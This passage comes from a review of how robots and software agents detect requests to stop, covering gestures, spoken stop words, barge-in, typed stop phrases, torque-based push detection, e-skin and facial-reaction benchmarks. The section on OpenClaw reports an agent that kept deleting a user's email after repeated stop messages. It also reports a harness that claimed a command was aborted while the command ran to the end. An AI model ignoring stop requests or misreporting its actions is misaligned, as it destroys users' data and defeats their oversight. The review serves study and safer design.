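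- Qwen2.5-VL did the reverse, with needless interventions in 33.1% of cases and missing ones in 1.9%.
- LLaVA-NeXT chose an immediate halt in 99.4% of the cases that called for one, but only 16.7% of its halts were correct.

A small group decided by consensus which responses in this benchmark count as correct, and some of their judgements are debatable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that a still image cannot show whether a waiting car is about to pull away. More importantly, they tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and four other models that are no more advanced. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. It is still useful to test separately whether a model can name a gesture and whether it can respond to it.

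A model that can process video may in practice rely on the speaker's words. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a newer model, Qwen3-VL, could identify which of 16 objects a speaker meant. From video of the speaker's gestures alone, a larger version was right 6.29% of the time, about the same as guessing (6.25%). It scored 19.12% from a transcript of the speech and 19.10% from the transcript and video together. The test was not about stopping, the model had no special training for it, and picking out an object from a gesture is much harder than recognizing a raised palm.

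Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *GIVE* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) argues that current models of this type treat handling objects as a purely text-driven task and overlook gestures. A robot that is clearing a table on a spoken instruction may therefore keep going when someone raises a palm in full view of its camera. *GIVE* addresses this by adding hand keypoints, which these models were supposed to make unnecessary. It draws them on the robot's camera images as a skeleton of the hand, with lines extending from the fingertips, and adds a written description of the gesture.

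### What hides a stop gesture, and what looks like one

Distance is the easiest visual problem to quantify. Foteinos and colleagues' cameras recorded images 480 pixels high. Kollakidou and colleagues give a 40-degree vertical field of view for the same camera model, so an 18-centimetre hand would be about 120 pixels tall at one metre but only 17 at seven metres. Seventeen pixels may still be enough to tell a fist from a palm, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers seven metres in half a second, the time FollowMe would need just to collect its five results. Foteinos and colleagues list one earlier dataset that extends to 25 metres but includes only five commands. Käs and colleagues left finger poses out of their gestures because a mobile robot often cannot see them clearly.

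Objects in front of a person hide keypoints. If a parked car covers a pedestrian's hips, software that scales every keypoint by the torso must estimate where the hips are, and a bad estimate shifts every other point. The network that Kollakidou and colleagues used partly addresses this. During training, it hides the joints that contributed most to its first prediction and learns to classify the gesture from the rest, so it depends less on any single joint.

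An ordinary camera may not produce a usable image in darkness. Song and colleagues say that radar has the advantage of working reliably in poor light, but their demonstrations varied the task and the background, not the lighting. Gloves and carried objects change the shape of the hand, and someone with a bag in each hand may be unable to show a hand. Foteinos and colleagues recorded students in casual clothes and warn that the results may not apply to responders in gloves, helmets and masks. In FollowMe, a hand holding a cup would probably count as neither open nor closed, and the robot would ignore it.

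Other gestures can look like "stop" even in a perfect image. Mahdi and colleagues list a hand raised to head level as thanks or a greeting and a hand raised overhead as a request to stop, so the two may differ by a few centimetres. They left out one of the stop gestures in the original collection, a side-to-side wave of the arm that means "Stop it!". Their results probably understate the problem, because that gesture is the one most likely to be mistaken for a friendly wave.

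A hand raised to get the robot's attention also looks like a stop gesture, but mistaking it for one matters less, since someone who wants a robot's attention will rarely mind if it halts. Mistaking a stop gesture for a greeting is much worse, because the robot keeps moving towards a person who has asked it to stop.

### Posed clips and continuous use

Nearly all of these figures come from images or clips in which someone performs a known gesture in front of the camera. Mahdi and colleagues also trimmed their clips to the frames that contain the gesture and cropped them to the pedestrian. A robot on a pavement has to find for itself where a gesture begins and ends, among hours of other movements such as people scratching their heads or checking their phones.

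Because few pedestrians gesture, needless stops are more common than the accuracy figures suggest. Bossen and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians communicated explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings. Suppose a robot encounters 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 27 gesture, and its software correctly classifies 96% of those who gesture and 96% of those who don't. It will detect about 26 of the 27 gestures but also raise about 39 false alarms, so most of its alarms will be false.

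Missed stops also become more common, because every step has to work. In Rollo's tests, FollowMe recognized its user in 91% of the images that included the user among other people. Rollo deliberately set the threshold so that the robot would briefly lose its user rather than follow the wrong person. This is sensible for following, but it makes the robot more likely to miss the user's gestures. If the robot accepts a gesture only when it has recognized the user in the same image, and the errors are independent, the 99% success rate for open hands falls to about 90%, which moves open hands from the first row of the smoothing table to the second.

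To judge a robot for continuous use, a buyer would want to know what share of real requests it misses, how many times an hour it stops needlessly and how long it takes to respond. Rollo came closest to measuring these in a live trial. Ten people each led the robot once along a predefined path through a laboratory with obstacles and other people, and stopped it at the end with an open hand. The results show the robot's path in each run, but not how long anyone had to hold up a hand before it paused.

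## Stop words, unfinished commands and tone of voice

People can shout "stop" from behind a robot, where it cannot see a raised palm, and they can do so in the dark or with both hands full. The word is also harder to mistake for a greeting than a raised arm is. The main drawback of speech is delay, because a word takes a few tenths of a second to say and many voice systems do not act until the speaker has finished the sentence and stopped talking.

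### Two ways to listen for "stop"

A keyword detector listens continuously for a few words, much as a smart speaker listens for its name. Several times a second, a small neural network scores how closely the last second or so of sound matches each word, and the robot halts if any score passes a threshold. The detector can run on a cheap chip inside the robot, without an internet connection.

A stop-word detector can also trigger needless stops. If it makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would still cause three or four needless stops an hour. It also misses any request that doesn't contain a word on its list.

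The other design transcribes everything and uses a language model to work out what the speaker wants. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of speech models, describes the traditional version as a chain of separate programs. One detects speech, the next transcribes it, a language model decides on a response, and a synthesizer speaks it. This design can handle phrases like "that's far enough", which are unlikely to be on a list of stop words, but every program in the chain adds delay.

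Suppose a robot is carrying a box towards the wrong door, and a man says "Wait, not th—" before he runs out of breath. The table uses assumed times of 0.3 seconds to say "wait" and 0.7 seconds to say the whole fragment, with 0.1 seconds for the keyword detector, 0.3 for transcription and 0.5 for the language model. The distances don't include braking.

| Design | Delay from the first sound | Distance at walking pace |
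|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector with "wait" on its list | 0.4 seconds | 0.5 metres |
| Transcription and language model, run after each word | 1.1 seconds | 1.4 metres |
| Transcription and language model, run after 0.8 seconds of silence | 2.3 seconds | 3 metres |
| Transcription and language model, run after 3 seconds of silence | 4.5 seconds | 6 metres |
| Keyword detector with only "stop" on its list | Never stops | – |

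With the three-second rule, two thirds of the delay is silence. Designers can't simply shorten the silence, because people pause in the middle of what they are saying. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice models that can listen while they speak, used recordings in which speakers paused for 0.2 to 1.0 seconds and then continued. A system that treated every such pause as the end of an instruction would often act before the speaker had finished giving it.

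It makes sense for a robot to act on a request to stop at the first word, and to wait for the end of the sentence only before starting a new movement. An unfinished sentence is often enough to justify stopping. If someone telling a robot which door to avoid gets only as far as "Wait, not th—", the robot can halt first and find out which door they meant afterward. Software can also act before a sentence ends by monitoring a transcript. The system in *Duplex Conversation* (2022) checked for interruptions every time its running transcript changed.

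### A robot arm that halts at "STOP"

Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, combined parts of both designs on a Universal Robots arm. An online service transcribes everything the operator says. If the transcript contains "STOP", the software bypasses the language model and halts the arm until someone says "OKAY". Ordinary instructions reach the planning software only if they end with "execute", a rule that replaced an earlier one based on three seconds of silence.

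This arm would keep moving if someone said "Wait, not th—", because the phrase contains neither "stop" nor "execute". Requiring "execute" is a good way to prevent the arm from starting on half an instruction, but it also makes the arm ignore nearly everything a person might say to interrupt it.

Three people tested the system with 30 commands. Mean accuracy was 0.979, and Sangchai and colleagues report that the system detected the stop word in all trials. The mean mostly reflects long commands such as "Pick up the red cube and place it on the table, execute." That command scored 12 out of 12, which matches its number of words. "Stop" scored 1 out of 1 for each speaker, so the perfect detection rate seems to be based on three utterances. A system that missed half of all stop words would detect three in a row one time in eight. Three speakers are also too few to show whether the system works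 less well for some accents.

When someone said the stop word while the arm was moving, the arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to halt. At 25 centimetres per second, it would travel 35 centimetres in that time, far enough to reach a hand. The stop word skips the language model but still goes through the online service, so a keyword detector on the robot itself would probably be faster. It would also keep working if the internet connection failed.

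### Interruptions and "uh-huh"

Barge-in is speech that interrupts a machine while it is talking or acting. The simplest way to handle it is to stop whenever anyone speaks, but most speech is not a request to stop. When *Duplex Conversation* examined past conversations with a system that used simple rules, only 11% of the barge-ins it had detected were real. It divides the false ones into four groups:

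- The user had no intention of interrupting and was only greeting the system or showing that they were listening.
- The sound was background noise or somebody else's voice.
- The system heard its own voice.
- The system had begun its reply too early, so the user's last word sounded like an interruption.

A robot's own speech can also cause the third problem. If the robot announces "I will stop at the lift", it may trigger its own keyword detector.

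Researchers call a listener's "uh-huh" or "yeah" a backchannel. It usually means "go on", so a machine that halts at every backchannel will often stop when the listener wants it to continue. The first few words may not show whether the user is agreeing or interrupting. *DuplexSLA* (2026) presents a voice model that keeps talking when the user says "You are right" but falls silent at "You are right, but the project schedule is tight". The two begin identically, so no model can reliably tell them apart until the speaker reaches "but". This model processes sound in 0.16-second pieces, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the speaker to get that far.

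Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of error. In one test, the model was supposed to stop talking when someone interrupted with a substantive remark. In another, it was supposed to keep talking through backchannels, speech addressed to someone else and background voices.

| Model | Stopped when interrupted | Delay | Kept talking when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 seconds | 57.2% |
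| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 seconds | 70.0% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 seconds | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 seconds | 72.5% |
| Moshi | 98.0% | 0.96 seconds | 46.8% |
| Freeze-Omni | 94.7% | 1.80 seconds | 82.4% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95.1% | 5.20 seconds | 91.9% |

The four commercial models ranked highest. They never missed an interruption but stopped needlessly in 27.5–42.8% of the cases where they should have continued. Moshi was the quickest to stop and the most easily disturbed, while Raon-SpeechChat was the slowest to stop and the least easily disturbed. On average, the models kept talking through 85–91% of backchannels, so these were not the main cause of needless stops. The models must have done much worse with side conversations and background voices, which are common wherever a robot works among people.

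This test does not show that the commercial models would always stop for a frightened person. The interruptions were remarks such as "And for the speech recognition part, we need a microphone", and the models had only their own speech to stop. A shouted "stop" is about as short as an "uh-huh", and the researchers identified backchannels in their recordings partly by looking for utterances of three words or fewer. A model that has learned to keep talking through short sounds might also talk through "no, wait".

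### Robots that accept spoken interruptions

Robots driven by vision-language-action models usually receive an instruction at the start of a task. They cannot respond to "stop" unless something processes speech while they move. *Processing Natural Language About Ongoing Actions* (2016) solved this problem for a simulated robot by separating the program that handled language from the one that controlled movement. New requests could then interrupt, resume or override an action in progress. Several recent systems apply a similar idea to neural networks.

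In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of the same model on a humanoid robot. One copy controls the movement while the other handles whatever the user says. If the second copy detects that the user wants the robot to stop, it begins its output with a halt marker. The surrounding software then ends the first copy's work and sends a halt command to the robot.

Liu and colleagues inserted a user's "Stop!" at random points in recordings of robot actions and trained the model to answer with the halt marker. The model answered none of the emergency-stop requests correctly before training and all of them afterward. Its typical errors before training, across all the instructions, included replying that it could not interact with the physical world.

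On the real robot, the spoken emergency stop worked in all 30 trials. This is much better evidence than three utterances, though a system that missed 5% of requests would still succeed in all 30 trials about one time in five. The researchers don't report how long the stop took. Spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, and a stop should be faster because the halt marker comes first and the robot doesn't have to wait for synthesized speech.

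The robot did less well when users told it to switch tasks, succeeding in 93.3% of trials. In the failed trials, the model treated the new instruction as conversation, so the robot answered aloud and carried on with the old task. A less explicit request to stop could fail in the same way. If the model took "Wait, not th—" for a question, the robot might ask what the man meant while still walking through the wrong door.

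Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, tested a single model with a simulated robot arm. It stopped for 94.3% of commands such as "Pause here" and "Hold it right there". The test also checked for needless stops, and the model correctly carried on every time the user asked a general question or said nothing. However, a general-knowledge question is easy to distinguish from "Pause here", and remarks that fall between the two are harder to classify.

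This model processes sound in one-second blocks, so it doesn't process a word at the start of a block until nearly a second later. Wang and colleagues suggest that long blocks make it easier for the model to learn when to respond. If they are right, the design trades speed for some of its accuracy, which is reasonable in conversation but doubtful for an emergency stop.

*CIRRA* (2026) covers how a humanoid robot handles new instructions during a task. The system can interrupt some parts of the task immediately, others only at the next safe point, and others only once they are finished. The researchers ran 125 trials to test whether new instructions took effect when these rules said they should. The rules make sense for a change of plan, because halting at a bad moment can make the robot drop what it is holding. But if someone shouts "stop" because the robot is about to hit them, a robot that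 finishes part of its task first has failed to respond to the request.

### Why "no", "whoa" and "careful" depend on context

Many spoken requests to stop contain no stop word. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was holding a bowl while clearing a table when someone told it "that's not trash". The robot put the bowl back down. Two models control the robot. One chooses the next small step, such as picking up a cup, and the other turns that step into movement. The first model normally chooses again every second, but it does so immediately when the user speaks.

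The remark makes sense only with the camera image, which shows what "that" refers to. Shi and colleagues found that a version of the robot trained without invented user remarks ignored such comments. They measured how well the robot's chosen steps matched what the user wanted, not how often or how quickly it stopped, so the study does not show how this approach would perform in an emergency.

Context matters even more for single words:

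- **"No"** may be a request to stop, but it may also answer the robot's own question. If the robot has just asked "Should I stop?", it means the opposite.
- **"Whoa"** can express alarm or admiration. A person who says it while a robot does a backflip is probably enjoying the show.
- **"Careful"** usually asks the robot to continue more slowly. A robot that froze while handing over a full cup of coffee would not be doing what the speaker wanted, although it would rarely do much harm.

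What a robot has just said, what it is holding and when it last changed direction can help it choose between these meanings. A "no" half a second after the gripper turns towards a vase is much more likely to be about the vase than a "no" during a long, uneventful drive down a corridor. A keyword detector uses none of this context, so its list should include "stop" and "wait" but probably not "careful".

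Even "stop" can cause false halts, because a detector that responds to the word alone will also halt for "don't stop" and "meet me at the bus stop." For most slow robots, a quick response is worth these unnecessary halts.

### Tone of voice

A transcript also leaves out how a person says something. Kismet, an expressive robot head built at MIT, ignored the words and used the pitch and energy of a voice to classify speech as approval, prohibition, a bid for attention, comfort or neutral. Breazeal and Aryananda described the software in 2002. They based these categories on how adults speak to infants, who can respond to a sharp tone before they understand the word "no".

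Using tone of voice to stop a machine is attractive because it does not depend on a list of words or a particular language. Even a scream that produces no useful transcript has pitch and energy. But few people will speak to a delivery robot in the exaggerated tone they use with babies. Loudness alone is also a poor guide, because people may shout routine instructions from far away or in a noisy factory.

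Tone can change the meaning of a short response even when nobody is alarmed. In the *DuplexAct* recordings, "mhm" could mean "go on," while an uncertain "hmm?" showed that the listener was lost. Dong and colleagues used both the sound and the transcript to sort these responses. The models they tested usually kept talking, as they should have, but rarely adjusted what they said. When they kept talking, they gave a simpler explanation in only 5.7% of the cases where a "hmm?" called for one, and a shorter explanation in only 4.5% of the cases where a "yeah, yeah" did. A robot with the same weakness might correctly decide that a hesitant "okay..." is not a command to stop, but then continue at full speed.

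Frightened speech is harder to recognize, and these systems had little exposure to it. The interruptions in *DuplexAct* came from ordinary conversations, meetings, interviews and customer service calls, while Wang and colleagues relied on synthesized speech. Shouting raises the pitch of a voice and lengthens its vowels, so a recognizer trained on calm speech may do worst on urgent requests to stop, which matter most. Developers could test for this with inexpensive recordings of volunteers shouting "stop" over motor noise from several metres away, which would reveal at least the obvious failures.

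Until such tests exist, tone is more useful as additional evidence than as a command. A robot could slow down at a sharp, sudden "hey!" while it processes the words, but it need not slow down for a cheerful one. A calm voice should not count against a clear "stop", because some people stay calm in emergencies.

### The agent that kept deleting email

Typed messages have no accent, background noise or missing syllables, yet Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email through four of them in February 2026. In the screenshots Willison describes, Yue wrote "What's going on?" at 6:00 pm, "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

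OpenClaw had a stop function, but it apparently responded to very few phrases. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the earlier version was tested with single words such as "stop", "wait" and "abort". Yue's messages were all longer than one word, so the program probably passed them on as ordinary conversation. "STOP OPENCLAW" failed, but "stop" alone might have worked.

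The Openclaw Newsletter lists the longer set of phrases under release 2026.2.24, a number that matches the date of the day after Willison's post. OpenClaw's current list includes all three of Yue's commands almost word for word, so her case very likely prompted the change. The longer list is useful, but it best suits cases like hers, and the next person in a panic may misspell "stop" or type "nonono".

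The phrases count only when a user sends them as a separate message, because the same words can begin an instruction for the agent to follow, such as "Stop sending me the weekly summary" or "wait for Maria's reply before you archive this." Typed messages have clear boundaries, but a keyword detector for speech cannot as easily tell a lone "stop" from one inside a longer sentence unless it waits to check whether the speaker continues.

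### How a message can interrupt a running agent

A software agent works in a loop in which a language model selects an action, such as running a command, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model cannot read a new message while the command is running. According to *Steering queue*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary message normally waits until the program next calls the model and does not interrupt a command in progress. If that command deletes a thousand emails one by one, the model may not read "Do not do that" until all of them are deleted.

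In OpenClaw, users can choose a different setting, in which a new message aborts the run. This would catch every wording of a stop request, including misspelled ones, but it would also abort the run when someone typed "thanks, looks good". People often write to a working agent to adjust the task, and an agent that stopped at every such message would be as tiresome as a voice assistant that fell silent at every "uh-huh". *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) presents a test built on these messages, in which users add to, revise or withdraw part of a request while an agent is using a website.

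An agent could combine fixed stop phrases with a two-model design based on VITA-E's. While the first model works, a second, smaller model would read each message as it arrives and decide whether the user wants the agent to stop. The fixed phrases would still stop the agent quickly, without depending on either model's judgement.

Recognizing the message is only the start. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out what the program around the model must do once it has accepted a stop:

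1. Start no new commands and send no new requests to the model. The program should check for a stop before each one, because a single check per round can let a command slip through.
2. Deal with commands that are already running, normally by ending them together with any processes they have started.
3. Withdraw any open requests for approval. Otherwise, a late click on "Allow" could still run the step.
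4. Stop any helper agents that the main agent has started.
5. Tell the model truthfully what finished, what was cut short and what never began.

Joshi's own program failed part of this test. When he interrupted a 30-second command in one of its modes, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. This happened in all three attempts. A false report like this can be worse than no report. Yue ran to her computer because she could see that the agent was still working, and a message saying "aborted" might have persuaded her to stay where she was.

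Results from the abandoned run may also still be on the way when the stop arrives. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) addresses this problem for servers that run language models. When a new plan replaces an old one, the server has to revoke the old plan's authority so that its leftover output can't reach the user or change anything. A program that stops an agent needs the same protection, because a reply already in transit could otherwise trigger another deletion.

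According to Yue, the agent did not wait for her approval because it had lost her instruction to confirm before acting. She said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, and the summary left out the instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a later exchange in which the agent told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. The agent's answer is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

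Joshi recommends that a summary keep the user's typed messages word for word, as far as space allows, and that the program reload standing rules from their original source. Enforcing the rule outside the conversation would be safer still, with the program itself blocking any deletion that lacks approval. The same applies to a request to stop, because if it exists only in the conversation, the next summary could lose it too, and the agent might start deleting again.

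## Touch, flinching and facial reactions

A person standing next to a robot arm can push it away faster than they can say a word. A push also makes clear which machine the person means, which a shout or a raised palm often does not. Many arms can detect a push without a camera or microphone, using the measurements they already use to control their joints.

### How a robot arm feels a push

The arm's software can use a model of the arm's mass and shape to calculate how the arm should move when the motors apply a given torque, or turning force. If the arm moves differently, something outside is probably pushing on it. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) compares several ways to detect the difference. The most direct is to calculate the outside torque from the joints' acceleration. But robots typically measure only joint positions, and calculating acceleration from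 position adds a lot of noise.

Haddadin and colleagues favour a method based on momentum, which depends on speed rather than acceleration. The software keeps updating a residual, *r*, which has one value for each joint:

*r*(*t*) = *K* [ *p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (*τ*ₘ − *β* + *r*) d*s* ]

- *t* is the current time, and *s* runs through every moment from the start until *t*.
- *p* is the arm's momentum, *M*(*q*)*q̇*, and *p*(0) is its momentum at the start. Here *q* lists the joint angles, *q̇* lists the joint speeds, and the matrix *M*(*q*) describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration in its current pose.
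- *τ*ₘ lists the torques that the motors apply.
- *β* covers gravity and the forces that moving joints exert on one another. It equals *g*(*q*) − *C*(*q*, *q̇*)ᵀ*q̇*, where *g* is the torque due to gravity, *C* is a matrix of centrifugal and Coriolis terms, and ᵀ means that the matrix is transposed.
- *K* contains a positive gain for each joint, which sets how quickly the residual responds.

The integral adds up the momentum that the arm should have gained from its motors, from gravity and from its own movement. Any difference from the actual momentum comes from outside the arm or from errors in the model. The residual also appears inside the integral, which makes it settle at the size of the outside torque instead of growing for as long as someone pushes. If the model is accurate and friction is negligible, the formula simplifies to

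d*r*/d*t* = *K*(*τ*ₑₓₜ − *r*)

where *τ*ₑₓₜ is the outside torque. The residual climbs towards this torque during a push and falls back to zero when the person lets go.

Suppose *K* is 50 per second and the robot counts any residual above 2 newton-metres as contact. If someone pushes half a metre from a joint with a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, the residual passes the threshold in less than 5 milliseconds. With a push of 5 newtons it takes 32 milliseconds, far less time than anyone needs to say "stop". A push of 3 newtons produces only 1.5 newton-metres of torque, so the residual never reaches the threshold and the robot doesn't detect the contact.

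Engineers can set the threshold by running the arm through its normal movements without touching it, recording the largest residual and adding a small margin. As Haddadin and colleagues point out, this keeps false alarms rare, but the robot may miss light touches and respond late to soft ones. According to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), a poorly chosen gain can in extreme cases cause false detections that make the robot less efficient.

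Another way to make an arm more sensitive to collisions is to filter out slow changes in the residual, since impacts are sudden and model errors mostly change slowly. But someone who leans steadily on an arm to hold it back also produces a slow change, so the filter would hide one of the clearest requests to stop. An arm that works near people should therefore also track slow forces separately.

The residual also shows roughly where the contact is. A push on the fourth link of a seven-joint arm affects the first four joints but not the last three. Finding the exact point is harder. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint limb moving in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (its position and two components of force) but the joints provide only two measurements.

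### Collision, guidance or a request to stop

Someone who touches a robot's arm may have bumped into it by accident, may want to guide it, or may be pushing it away to make it stop. Haddadin and colleagues treat classifying a contact, for instance as accidental or intentional, as a separate step that depends on context. Their survey concentrates on the earlier steps, which do not depend on context. A poster from DFKI, a German AI research centre, suggests judging intention from the size and frequency of the external torque, but lists this as future work.

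Even so, the three kinds of contact tend to differ in ways a robot could measure:

| Contact | How the force usually changes | Usual direction | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental collision | Rises suddenly | Against the arm's movement | Stop |
| Guidance | Builds gradually and continues | Where the person wants the arm to go | Pause, then follow |
| Push meaning "stop" | Rises suddenly or gradually and continues until the arm stops | Against the arm's movement | Stop |

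A robot will often confuse a collision with a push meant to stop it, because both oppose its movement. This does little harm, since the robot should stop in either case. If the person is pushing to guide the arm, the robot should respond differently, but pausing first delays them only a moment, and their next action helps show what they meant. Someone guiding the arm will keep pushing after it pauses, while someone who only wanted it to stop will probably let go or step away.

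The worst response to a person's push is to push back. A conventional position controller in a robot arm treats any departure from the planned path as an error and increases the motor torque to correct it. Unless separate software detects the contact, the arm pushes harder against the person trying to stop it.

Better hardware could make guidance easier to recognize. Benford and colleagues suggest giving robot arms small handles and finger holds, because the dancers in their workshops controlled the arms better when they could grip them. If a handle also contained a touch sensor, the robot could treat a hand on the handle as guidance and a push anywhere else as a request to stop. It could still misread a touch, because people in a hurry would sometimes grab the handle to stop the arm.

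Pausing can also be unsafe, because, as Haddadin and colleagues warn, a robot that stops after a collision may block a person or restrict their movement. If an arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped, so the arm should yield or back away instead. Benford and colleagues would like arms to increase their resistance gradually as they approach a safety limit. The dancers could then have felt the limit coming, instead of the arm freezing abruptly without warning.

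Yielding creates another problem for a humanoid, because it may fall on the person grabbing it if it goes limp. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) note in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* that engineers have to design a humanoid's reaction to a collision carefully so that the robot stays stable.

According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the humanoid kept marching in place while three employees held it, and froze in the middle of a dance move when they deactivated it. The employees blamed human error, and KTVU says it is unclear whether a software glitch was involved. A humanoid has to counteract pushes to stay upright, so this robot's software may have treated the employees' hands as a disturbance to its balance.

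From the video, we can conclude only that this robot did not treat physical restraint as a reason to stop. A designer could change that without solving the whole problem of recognizing people's intentions. A dancing robot should stop if it meets strong resistance for more than a second or so, whether it has hit a table or a waiter is holding its arms.

### A skin that recognizes a poke

Joint measurements miss some touches. If someone squeezes one link of a robot arm equally hard from both sides, the forces cancel and the joints register nothing. A startled person may well squeeze, which is why some enabling switches stop a robot when the worker grips harder. A heavy load can also shift the joint sensors' readings. A pressure-sensitive skin avoids both problems.

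Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin*, covered a Universal Robots arm with patches of electronic skin that contain 2,112 sensing points. Each point measures pressure 50 times a second. A neural network takes the last two seconds of readings and each point's position in space, and classifies the touch as a poke, a grab, a stroke or a double pat. The positions matter because the arm bends. If the software treats the skin as a flat sheet, a resting hand and a gripping hand can produce the same pattern of pressure.

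In a demonstration, people assembling a metal frame used touch alone to control the arm as it fetched parts for them. A poke paused or restarted the arm, a double pat sent it to its next position, and a grab opened or closed its gripper.

The researchers trained the network on 581 touches and set aside another 95 for a final test. The network classified 96.1% correctly in validation, when the researchers were still comparing designs, and 91.1% in the final test. Guessing among four equally common gestures would be right 25% of the time. An older type of network scored 95.7% in validation but 80.4% in the final test. The newer network classifies a touch in about 4 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the touch itself, which typically lasts just under a second.

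These results are good, but Jiang and colleagues kept the arm still while recording the touches so that the signals would be stable. Someone who wants an arm to stop will usually touch it while it is moving, and may hit it or shove it with a forearm rather than poke it with a finger. The overall accuracy also does not show how many of the errors were missed pokes.

The commands themselves are a bigger concern, because they are reasonable for a trained worker but could go wrong with a visitor. Since a poke both pauses and resumes the arm, a frightened person who pokes it twice could stop it and immediately start it again. If the network classifies the two pokes as a double pat, the arm moves to its next position. A person who grabs the arm to hold it back may make it drop a metal part.

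A safer design would pause the arm at any firm, unexpected touch and classify the touch afterwards. A simple pressure threshold would trigger the pause, and the network would only determine what the arm does next. A poke alone should never restart an arm that a poke has stopped. The arm would stop needlessly when a worker brushed against it, but an assembly line could tolerate a few needless stops more easily than an arm that failed to stop when shoved.

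### Reactions that nobody means as commands

People also frown, glance at a colleague or step back when a robot does something unexpected, and they may do so well before they decide to stop it. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions as a way for robots to detect their own mistakes, and results from the ERR@HRI challenges can be compared over several years. In each challenge, teams work from the same data, and the organizers score their software on people it was not trained on. To protect privacy, the organizers of the first two challenges released only measurements extracted from their recordings, such as facial movements and voice loudness.

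*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used 89 sessions in which 23 employees talked to a robot that coached them in well-being exercises at work. The data cover the face, voice and body. Annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the person seemed uncomfortable even though the robot had not made one.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used about 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. One task was to detect the machine's errors. The other was to detect when the user tried to interrupt and correct it, with or without words, which is close to detecting an informal stop signal.

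*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), the third challenge, uses webcam videos of people's faces. In one set, 45 people watched 46 clips, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. In the other, 29 people watched 30 clips that stopped before the outcome, and predicted whether things would end well or badly.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In the 2024 test recordings, the robot was making a mistake only 17% of the time, so software that never reported a mistake would be right 83% of the time. The organizers' model was right only 71% of the time. The table instead uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, and AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a negative one. Guessing yields a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUC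 of 0.50.

| Year | What the model had to detect | People in the test | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robot mistakes | 5 | 54% balanced accuracy |
| 2024 | User discomfort | 5 | 57% balanced accuracy |
| 2024 | Either of these | 5 | 50% balanced accuracy |
| 2025 | Errors by the machine | 5 | 0.59 AUC |
| 2025 | Users' attempts to interrupt | 5 | 0.70 AUC |
| 2026 | Whether the viewer is watching a failure | 9 | 50% balanced accuracy |
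| 2026 | Whether the viewer expects a bad outcome | 6 | 0.56 AUC |

Most of these scores are barely better than guessing. They come from fairly simple baseline models that the organizers supplied, and competing teams beat them in 2025 and 2026, so software can do better than these scores. The tests also include so few people that one unusually expressive person could change a score noticeably.

Attempts to interrupt were the easiest to detect, perhaps because people make them on purpose, but the baseline would still be a poor stop detector. When Cao and colleagues simulated continuous use, it detected 29% of the interruptions, which fits 9 out of 31, and raised 97 false alarms. If the 20 test sessions were of average length, they lasted about three hours in total, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would have halted roughly every two minutes.

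The 2026 baseline for recognizing failures had a different weakness. It classified nearly every case as a failure, so it scored well on the videos of failures, which made up 87% of the test, and very badly on the others. The task of predicting a bad outcome is more relevant to stopping, because a robot that reacts only after a failure is too late. The correct answer in this task was the viewer's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. This suits a stop signal, which also expresses what a person expects or fears.

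However, the viewers were watching videos at home and knew that nothing could hit them, and the clips of their anticipation lasted only about two seconds. People in real danger from a robot probably react more strongly, so the low scores are weak evidence about how well software could detect a frightened person.

None of the challenges requires a model to detect flinching or stepping back. Both should be easier to see than a frown, especially from several metres away, because they involve the whole body, but they can still be hard to interpret. Someone who steps back from a delivery robot on a narrow pavement may be afraid of it or politely letting it pass. In the second case, stopping would be a mistake, and the robot and the person may end up waiting for each other.

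Timing could help separate these cases. A person who jerks backwards just after the robot speeds up is more likely to be reacting to it than a person who steps aside while the robot is far away. The robot can record exactly when it speeds up or turns, so it could check whether people's movements tend to follow its own.

### Learning from many faces

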